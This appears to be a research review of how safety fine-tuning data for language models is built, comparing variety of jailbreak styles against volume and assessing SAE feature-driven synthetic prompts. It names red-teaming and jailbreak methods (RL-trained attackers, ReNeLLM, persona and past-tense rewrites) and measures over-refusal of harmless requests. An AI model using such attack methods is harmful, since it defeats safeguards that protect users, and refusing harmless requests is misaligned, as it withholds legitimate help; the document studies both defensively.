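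To isolate the effect of variety, a study has to compare training sets of the same size whose prompts are equally effective and have equally good answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models*, kept the number of prompts fixed. They first trained an attacker to write varied, successful prompts. To avoid mode collapse, the attacker learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt with a third of the best reward still appears a third as often as the best prompt. In a second stage, they retrained the original attacker on the successful, natural-sounding prompts that the first stage found.

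They then generated 1,024 prompts with each of six methods and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, on refusals to each set. Finally, they attacked every copy with prompts from all six methods. The copy trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts was the most robust to the other reinforcement learning methods. None of the other five copies was robust to the two-stage attacker.

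The prompt sets were the same size but differed in effectiveness. Before training, the two-stage prompts got toxic answers from Gemma 85% of the time, compared with 12% for the first stage alone and 0% for a method with a novelty bonus. A model may learn little from prompts that never succeed, however varied they are. The fairest comparison is with a method rewarded only for toxic answers, which succeeded 98% of the time but produced nearly the same prompt repeatedly. The copy of Gemma trained on that method's prompts also failed against the two-stage attacker, which low effectiveness can't explain.

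Training on varied prompts clearly works better than training on a single prompt repeated a thousand times. But no developer would choose to train on one repeated prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether fifty styles are better than ten. The evidence for robustness to other attackers is also weak, because most of those attackers rarely succeeded even before the training.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) later turned this kind of experiment into a general test, in which researchers train on one method's prompts and attack with another's. It pairs every prompt with a standard refusal, so differences in answer quality can't affect the comparison.

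In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) varied wording, topic and style separately. They had an uncensored model write harmful requests from the viewpoint of many invented characters, then rewrote the requests with six jailbreak methods. To test wording, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 of the original requests and on two less varied sets of the same size. One set contained the same kind of requests in simpler vocabulary, and the other, requests that closely resembled one another.

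The average attack success rate over seven benchmarks was 27% without safety training, 19% with either of the less varied sets and 12% with the original requests. An attack counted as successful only if the answer got the highest of five harm scores. The result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that variety of wording was a poor guide to the quality of training data. But although Wu and colleagues kept the number of prompts fixed, their sets probably differed in more than variety of wording. Requests with similar wording usually have similar topics too, and a model that simplifies a request may make it vaguer.

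The team tested attack styles using three versions of the same requests. One version rephrased every request as a question about the past. Another used ReNeLLM, a method that applies several changes to a request's wording and structure. The third mixed all six jailbreak methods. The table gives the ASR for each version, and its second and third rows are tests that the team rewrote in the style named.

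| Test | No safety training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

The mixed set did best on every test. A single style can transfer badly, as in the third row, where training on past-tense requests gave no protection against personas. The mixed set had an advantage in that row, though, because personas are one of its six methods. On DAN and JailbreakV, which other researchers compiled, it led ReNeLLM by only five or six percentage points.

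In the second row, the mixed set protected the model against past-tense attacks better than a set made up entirely of past-tense attacks. Variety might be the cause, but a difference in attack quality is at least as likely an explanation. Wu and colleagues kept a rewritten request in the mixed set only if it had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, and they apparently didn't filter the single-style sets this way. The experiment controls for topic and probably for quantity, but it can't separate the benefit of six styles from the benefit of stronger attacks.

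*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) finds a similar benefit without changing the prompts. The method pushes a model's activations in directions that make it more likely to comply, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Training with 64 dissimilar directions made the model as robust as training with the complete, much larger set, while using a single direction per round left it considerably more vulnerable. These directions are roughly the model's internal equivalent of attack styles. The result is fairly clean evidence that variety matters more than quantity, but nobody has shown that it carries over to written prompts.

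### Evidence that volume matters more

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. Their dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests in 27 detailed topics with about 20 attack styles. They trained four chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. Here the preferred answer was safe, and the other was an unsafe answer the model itself had given.

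The team tested the models only on broad topics and attack styles that were absent from the training data. They varied the number of training topics from one to six and the number of styles from one to twelve. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly, while more data had a stronger effect. They conclude that variety "helps with robustness but is not fundamental".

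This is the most direct comparison of variety with volume, and its result disagrees with Dabas and colleagues. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Developers had already given all four extensive safety training, which probably included many attack styles, so an additional style may not have taught them much. The experiment also used only twelve styles, compared with 397 primitives, so it could have missed an improvement that appears only once training covers a large share of the known techniques.

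The nine test styles were also not very varied. Seven are variants of one method, FuzzLLM. Another is a version of ReNeLLM, and the training data includes two other versions of that method. A training set with more styles might have done better on a broader test.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) supports variety, but with weaker controls. It trains a model to draft an answer, then check whether the draft is safe to give. Adding three more attack methods to the WildJailbreak prompts improved resistance to two methods absent from the training data, but it also made the training set larger. A model trained on 63,000 WildJailbreak prompts with draft-and-check answers resisted several attacks better than one trained on all 262,000 with the ordinary answers. The kind of answer used in training can therefore matter more than quadrupling the number of prompts, so studies of prompt variety should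 keep it constant.

### Topics seem to transfer better than attack styles

Writing prompts from features mostly adds topics, and variety in topics may improve robustness least. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, describes an experiment that fine-tuned older models and tested them on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and a new set that excluded requests similar to HarmBench's in wording or meaning. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell by 27.9% on HarmBench and by 26.1% on the new set, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to requests that the models had not seen.

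Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found a similar contrast. After training, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR varied little between the three unseen topics but considerably more between the unseen attack styles. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on only two of their 14 categories of harm, and it became safer in all 14. Compared with a model trained on all 14, it was slightly safer in those two categories but less safe in the other 12.

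These results make sense if a model learns a fairly general idea of harm from almost any set of harmful requests. A question about forging a sick note resembles one about forging a ticket, and a model that refuses one will often refuse the other. An attack style can hide what such requests have in common, so a model that learned to refuse plain requests may not refuse those written in that style.

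There is still reason to target missing features. All these studies tested broad categories such as fraud, weapons or health, and an average over a category can hide a rare subject on which the model still complies, which features are meant to reveal. But the studies suggest that adding a direct request for every missing feature may lower the average ASR less than the coverage score would suggest, and that part of the budget should go to attack styles.

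Testing only on plain requests can also make a training set with few styles look better than it is. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, every training set had 3,000 prompts. Training on AttaQ, an older set with repetitive wording and few disguises, lowered the ASR on HarmBench's plain requests to 1%, while training on their own mixed set lowered it to 2%. On AdvBench requests rewritten with personas, the ASR was 19% after training on AttaQ and 9% after training on the mixed set.

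### Diminishing returns and over-refusal

Adding more prompts has diminishing returns. In experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 examples, and only Qwen-2.5-7B kept improving steadily. Training on the full set lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* reports strong robustness after only 500 examples.

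WildJailbreak needed far more safety examples. The first 2,000 made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to behave correctly more than 95% of the time on harmful and harmless prompts combined. WildJailbreak started from a base model, whereas Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues were improving finished chat models. Its measure was also stricter, because it counted refusals of harmless prompts as errors.

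Adding harmful prompts beyond that point can make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama-3.1-70B, the safest of the four models after training, was also the most prone to this over-refusal. With close to 4,000 examples, it refused more than 20% of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that look toxic. Llama-3.1-8B took more examples to start over-refusing, but in an additional experiment with 50,000 it refused up to 35% of the main collection and 70% of its hardest questions. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

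The obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts, as WildJailbreak does, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend against mixing safe and unsafe requests in this kind of training. Their advice may suit a short round of DPO on a chat model that already answers harmless questions well. It is risky for a large set of adversarial variants. The WildJailbreak experiments found a rise in refusals of harmless adversarial prompts, and OR-Bench wouldn't show such a rise because it consists of plain questions. The training set needs more harmless counterparts as a developer adds attack styles.

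### How far results from one model carry over

Most of these experiments fine-tuned one or two models, and different models have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of this variation is due to chance. For each of 25 pretraining data recipes, they trained three small models with a billion parameters each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They then put each model through the same safety training twice with different seeds, producing 150 models.

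The researchers compared how often each jailbreak prompt got past a refusal in every pair of models. The correlation between two models' results was 0.984 when they shared a pretraining run, 0.811 when pretraining used a new seed but the same data, and 0.779 when the data changed too. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs when only the safety training had a new seed, but in 27% when the pretraining did.

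This means that chance in fine-tuning probably explains little of the difference between copies of one model fine-tuned on different prompt sets, such as the copies of Gemma that Lee and colleagues trained. But the best set may have done well because its styles happen to work on that particular model. A developer who wants to know whether 50 styles are better than ten should repeat the comparison on several separately pretrained models, and should not drop a style just because one of them already refuses prompts written in it.

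## Does writing prompts from features improve safety training?

The Qwen Team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on prompts written from features. The model then refused far fewer harmless requests than after training on the same number of ordinary safety examples, but it was no better at resisting attacks. The experiment covers one model, and no other team appears to have repeated it.

### The Qwen Team's experiment

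Each version of the model trained on 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a 2023 collection of general instructions and answers. All but one also trained on safety data. The real safety examples come from WildJailbreak, and the feature-driven ones come from descriptions of features in the layer-30 SAE. For comparison, a language model also wrote "random" safety examples without target features.

The main comparison fixes the safety data at 8,000 examples, of which 4,000 are real and 4,000 are either feature-driven or random. The team trained each version with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices instead. They then tested each version on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's test set.

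| Safety data | ASR | Over-refusal rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 40,000 real | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 200,000 real | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

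Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight:

$$\text{accuracy} = 100 - \frac{\text{ASR} + \text{over-refusal rate}}{2}$$

For the feature-driven version, this is 100 − (24.0 + 20.5)/2 = 77.75, and the other six rows fit the formula too.

The team point out that training on 8,000 examples, half of them generated from features, gives close to the accuracy of training on 120,000 real ones. They attribute this to targeting features, because random synthetic examples did hardly better than real ones. They also repeated the experiment with Gemini-3-Flash as the generator, but report no figures for it.

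The team also tested general abilities. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, the feature-driven version scored 53.2%, the random version 49.0% and the version with 8,000 real examples 53.1%. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the lead over real examples is a single prompt. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the feature-driven version scored 77.0%, ahead of the other two (74.5% and 73.7%) but behind the model without safety data (79.0%). The three versions scored within half a point of each other on knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning. Feature-driven data did not obviously harm general ability, and any benefit was small.

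### Where the gain comes from

Compared with random synthetic data, feature-driven data lowered the over-refusal rate by 15.5 points and raised the ASR by 4 points. Accuracy weights the two rates equally, so the drop in over-refusal added 7.75 points and the rise in ASR subtracted 2, for the reported gain of 5.75. The comparison with 8,000 real examples was similar, with over-refusal 14 points lower and the ASR 2 points higher.

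Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. If answering a harmful prompt is about four times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the feature-driven and random versions are equally good on this test (15.5/4 = 3.9). In the comparison with the 8,000 real examples, the break-even ratio is 7. A company whose users mostly ask harmless questions would probably welcome the change, but one worried about a few very dangerous answers might prefer the lower ASR.

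A model can also reduce over-refusal by refusing everything less often, which would raise its ASR as well. The feature-driven version shows both changes, so it might just be more permissive. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate permissiveness from better judgement:

$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful prompts refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless prompts refused})$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. If a model refuses both kinds of prompt equally often, its $d'$ is 0. Under the theory's assumptions, a general shift toward or away from refusing doesn't change $d'$.

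The feature-driven version refused 76% of harmful prompts and 20.5% of harmless ones, so its $d'$ is 0.71 + 0.82 = 1.53. The model with no safety data has a $d'$ of 1.20, compared with 1.20 for random synthetic data and 1.17 for 8,000 real examples. By this measure, 8,000 ordinary examples made the model more willing to refuse but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. $d'$ rises to 1.60 with 120,000 real examples and is 1.58 with 200,000.

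This suggests that training on feature-driven prompts made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If the random version refused only 20.5% of harmless prompts, it would comply with about 35% of harmful ones under the same assumptions, compared with 24% for the feature-driven version.

The harmless half of the synthetic data may explain the improvement. A generator asked to write harmless prompts about safety in general can produce easy ones, such as a question about smoke alarms. If it starts from the feature for cheating in exams, it has to write a harmless request close to a harmful one, such as a teacher asking where pupils hide their phones. The Qwen Team did not test this explanation.

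### How much could be due to chance?

*Qwen-Scope* doesn't state the number of test prompts, but all fourteen error rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. WildJailbreak's test set is large enough to supply them, with 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless adversarial prompts. If those counts are right, the feature-driven version answered 48 harmful prompts and refused 41 harmless ones, while the random version answered 40 and refused 72.

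The standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 3 percentage points for an ASR of 24% on 200 prompts. The table gives the difference between the feature-driven version and each of the other two at 8,000 safety examples, with the standard error of each difference in brackets.

| Measure | Against random synthetic | Against 8,000 real |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | +4.0 (4.1) | +2.0 (4.2) |
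| Over-refusal rate | −15.5 (4.4) | −14.0 (4.4) |
| Accuracy | +5.75 (3.0) | +6.0 (3.0) |
| $d'$ | +0.33 (0.19) | +0.36 (0.19) |

Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors. The drop in over-refusal is more than three, so the choice of test prompts is very unlikely to explain it. The ASR differences are small enough that chance could easily explain them. The differences in accuracy and $d'$ are borderline, so the evidence for fewer refusals is stronger than the evidence for better judgement. The true standard errors may be somewhat smaller, because each version presumably answered the same prompts and some prompts are hard for all of them.

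The comparison with 120,000 real examples is uncertain for the same reason. The feature-driven version is one point behind, but the plausible range runs from about seven points behind to five ahead.

A larger test would resolve much of this. A team needs about 1,700 harmful prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 20% and 24%. WildJailbreak's test set has enough harmful prompts for this, but too few harmless ones to estimate the over-refusal rate as precisely.

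More test prompts wouldn't remove the variation between training runs, though. The over-refusal rate seems sensitive to the details of training, since it went from 34.5% to 43.0% and then to 21.5% as the team added more data of the same kind. They report one result per mixture, so another run might give a noticeably different gap. The repeat with Gemini-3-Flash is somewhat reassuring, because a second set of feature-driven prompts led to a similar model. But the team apparently didn't generate new random prompts for it, so they repeated only one side of the comparison.

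### What the experiment leaves out

The most useful missing result is from a model trained on the 4,000 real examples alone, and it would be one of the easiest to obtain. The over-refusal rate was 3.5% without safety data and 34.5% with 8,000 real examples. If it is around 20% with 4,000, the feature-driven prompts may have changed very little, and the other two mixtures may just have made the model more cautious.

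The Qwen Team's results with large amounts of real data are also surprisingly weak. After training on 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, Jiang and colleagues' Llama 2 model had both error rates below 2% on the dataset's adversarial test prompts, while the Qwen Team's model had rates of 24% and 19%. Jiang and colleagues updated all the model's weights and used more general data, and the teams may also have judged answers differently. Still, such a large gap suggests that the Qwen Team's training didn't make full use of the real data. Feature-driven prompts might help less in a set-up where ordinary safety data works better.

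The method has several parts, and the experiment tests them only as a package. The table lists changes that would show which parts matter.

| Change to the experiment | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Keep prompts that fail the feature check | Whether the check improves training or only raises the coverage score |
| Train on direct requests only | How much the adversarial variants contribute |
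| Write prompts for features the seed set already covers | Whether filling gaps matters, or any specific description will do |
| Replace descriptions with a detailed list of topics | Whether the method needs an SAE at all |
| Use other layers and other models | Whether the gain depends on layer 30 of Qwen3-8B |

The feature check is the most important step to evaluate. The team describes it as the method's main advantage, and it is the only step after target selection that needs the model's activations. If training worked equally well without it, developers could write prompts from a public list of feature descriptions and skip the rest of the method.

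The tests also give little evidence of whether the method fills the gaps it is supposed to fill. The seed set, the recipe for the synthetic prompts and the test prompts all came from WildJailbreak, so the ASR doesn't show how the model handles unfamiliar attack styles, which is the problem that training on combined skills is meant to solve. Even if the model had learned to refuse harmful requests on 300 rare subjects, its WildJailbreak score might hardly change.

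A better test would measure how often each version of the model complies with new prompts for the missing features, written separately and kept out of training. About 80 harmful prompts per version would usually be enough to detect a drop in attack success rate from 40% to 20%. This test could show the benefit that the theory predicts, which the published results neither confirm nor rule out.

Other groups could run most of these experiments, since the SAEs and WildJailbreak are public. They couldn't rebuild the SAEs, because the Qwen Team trained them on the company's own pretraining data, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. That paper provides alternative SAEs, trained on the public text collection FineWeb-Edu, for Qwen3's instruction-tuned models. A replication could test whether both sets of SAEs lead to the same gain.

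### Choosing existing prompts by their features

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* comes closest to a second test. It uses features to choose prompts from existing datasets, so it can show whether feature coverage improves safety training, but not whether feature descriptions are useful for writing new prompts.

It finds safety-related features by comparing how often each one fires on safety data ($p_s$) and on general data ($p_g$):

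$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} - \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g}$$

Any feature with a positive score counts as safety-related. A feature that fires on 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones scores 3.0, while one that fires on 60% and 50% scores 0.4, so a rare but distinctive feature ranks higher than a common one. An algorithm then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. Counting features without dividing by length favours long jailbreaks, and a model trained on prompts selected this way became worse at refusing plain harmful requests.

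In one experiment, the researchers used several methods to choose sets of 1,200 prompts from the TRIDENT data and fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on each set. Across six tests, the model answered an average of 8.9% of harmful prompts unsafely after training on the feature-based selection, compared with 13.1% after random selection and 12.2% after selection by embedding clusters. The gain was largest on jailbreaks.

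Two details weaken this result. A set chosen for the lowest possible coverage did about as well as the random one (13.2%), although it should have done clearly worse if coverage were the cause. The study also reports no over-refusal rates for this comparison, so the safer model may simply have refused more often.

A larger experiment in the same study reports both. Each set in the table contains 2,400 examples, and the rates are averages over six tests with harmful prompts and five with harmless ones.

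| Training data | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| Selection from TRIDENT-Edge by features | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Difficult harmless prompts only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half selected harmful, half difficult harmless | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| The same, with features chosen by a language model | 4.4% | 39.1% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of choosing harmful prompts by their features, which had almost no effect on safety. The model was about as safe as with a random sample and refused slightly more harmless prompts. This seems to contradict the first experiment, but that experiment used a gentler training setting, which the researchers picked partly because it "clearly highlights the differences in the data". With stronger training, any 2,400 harmful prompts from this dataset seem to be enough.

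Adding difficult harmless prompts made a much larger difference. To produce them, a generator rewrites a harmless prompt until a safety classifier flags it, while a judge model checks that it is still harmless. A professional annotator found 91% of a sample of 200 suitable. Adding these prompts halved the over-refusal rate but led to about two more unsafe answers per hundred. The Qwen Team's results also show far fewer refusals and slightly more successful attacks, which is consistent with their gain coming from harmless prompts close to the boundary.

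The last row is less encouraging for the Qwen Team's method. Like the Qwen Team, the researchers had a language model judge from descriptions which features are relevant to safety, and it selected 11,470 of about 129,000. Training on the resulting data made the model equally safe but raised its over-refusal rate by 11 points. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the increase was only 3 points. The researchers think that a judge's idea of safety works well for harmful prompts but poorly for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. A developer who selects target features from descriptions could therefore also check which features fire unusually often on difficult harmless prompts, and add those.

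*SAFER* provides stronger evidence that features can locate influential examples. The team ranked about 102,000 answer pairs used to train reward models by the activity of 32 safety-related features, then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a few of the top-ranked pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data scored much lower on safety and almost the same on ordinary chat. But damaging a model this way is easier than improving it, since the original reward models already scored 92% and 95% on safety.

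Results outside safety are mixed. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used SAE features to choose 100 examples for general instruction training. With their method, Qwen3 8B trained on Alpaca got a combined score for answer quality and benchmarks of 20.5, compared with 18.6 for random examples and 21.7 and 22.6 for two methods without SAEs. For a Llama model trained on another dataset, their method came first of the three, but all the scores were below 2. They conclude that no method won decisively. Their procedure also picked the same four top features for both datasets, so these features probably describe instruction data in general, with little that is specific to either dataset.

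### Do SAEs beat simpler tools?

Researchers had been arguing about the practical value of SAEs for over a year when *Qwen-Scope* appeared. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a similar task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which need very little compute. Because of this and similar work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

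Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined several other uses of SAEs, including finding misleading patterns and quality problems in datasets. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. In a forum post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say they were repeatedly misled by good early results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against.

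This experience is a reason to be careful with the Qwen Team's comparison, because unguided synthetic prompts are not a strong baseline. Almost any list of specific subjects would make them less repetitive. A fairer baseline would have a language model propose a few hundred rare safety topics, drop those already in the seed set, and write the same number of harmful and harmless prompts for the rest. If feature-driven prompts still led to fewer refusals at the same ASR, the improvement could be attributed to the SAE. Li and colleagues tested their method against strong baselines, but for toxicity detection, and it did not clearly outperform them.

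SAEs may also fail to find a model's real features. Researchers can't check this directly because nobody knows what those features are, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of them. A similar failure in Qwen3-8B would undermine the claim that missing features reveal what the model has learned but hasn't connected to refusal. It would matter less for the prompts, because each description still summarises real passages of text and can suggest a useful subject even if the feature is an artefact.

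The main defence of SAEs is that critics have tested them on the wrong tasks. *Position* (2025) separates tasks where researchers already know the concept from those where they want to discover it. Probing for harmful intent belongs to the first group, since researchers have to define harmful intent and label examples. The paper argues that the negative results come from this group and that SAEs are still powerful tools for finding concepts nobody has specified.

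The Qwen Team's method includes both kinds of task. Searching for safety-relevant features that the seed set never activates is discovery, which a linear probe can't do because it has to be trained on a concept chosen in advance. The feature check is the other kind, because it tests whether a prompt expresses a concept that has already been described. A language model that reads the prompt might do this more reliably than the feature does. A probe might too, but it needs labelled examples, which are scarce for rare subjects, while the SAE feature is already available.

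A developer could therefore use the SAE to find subjects and a language model to check the prompts. If training then works at least as well as with the original check, SAEs are useful here because they find subjects, and inaccurate features in the dictionary would matter less.
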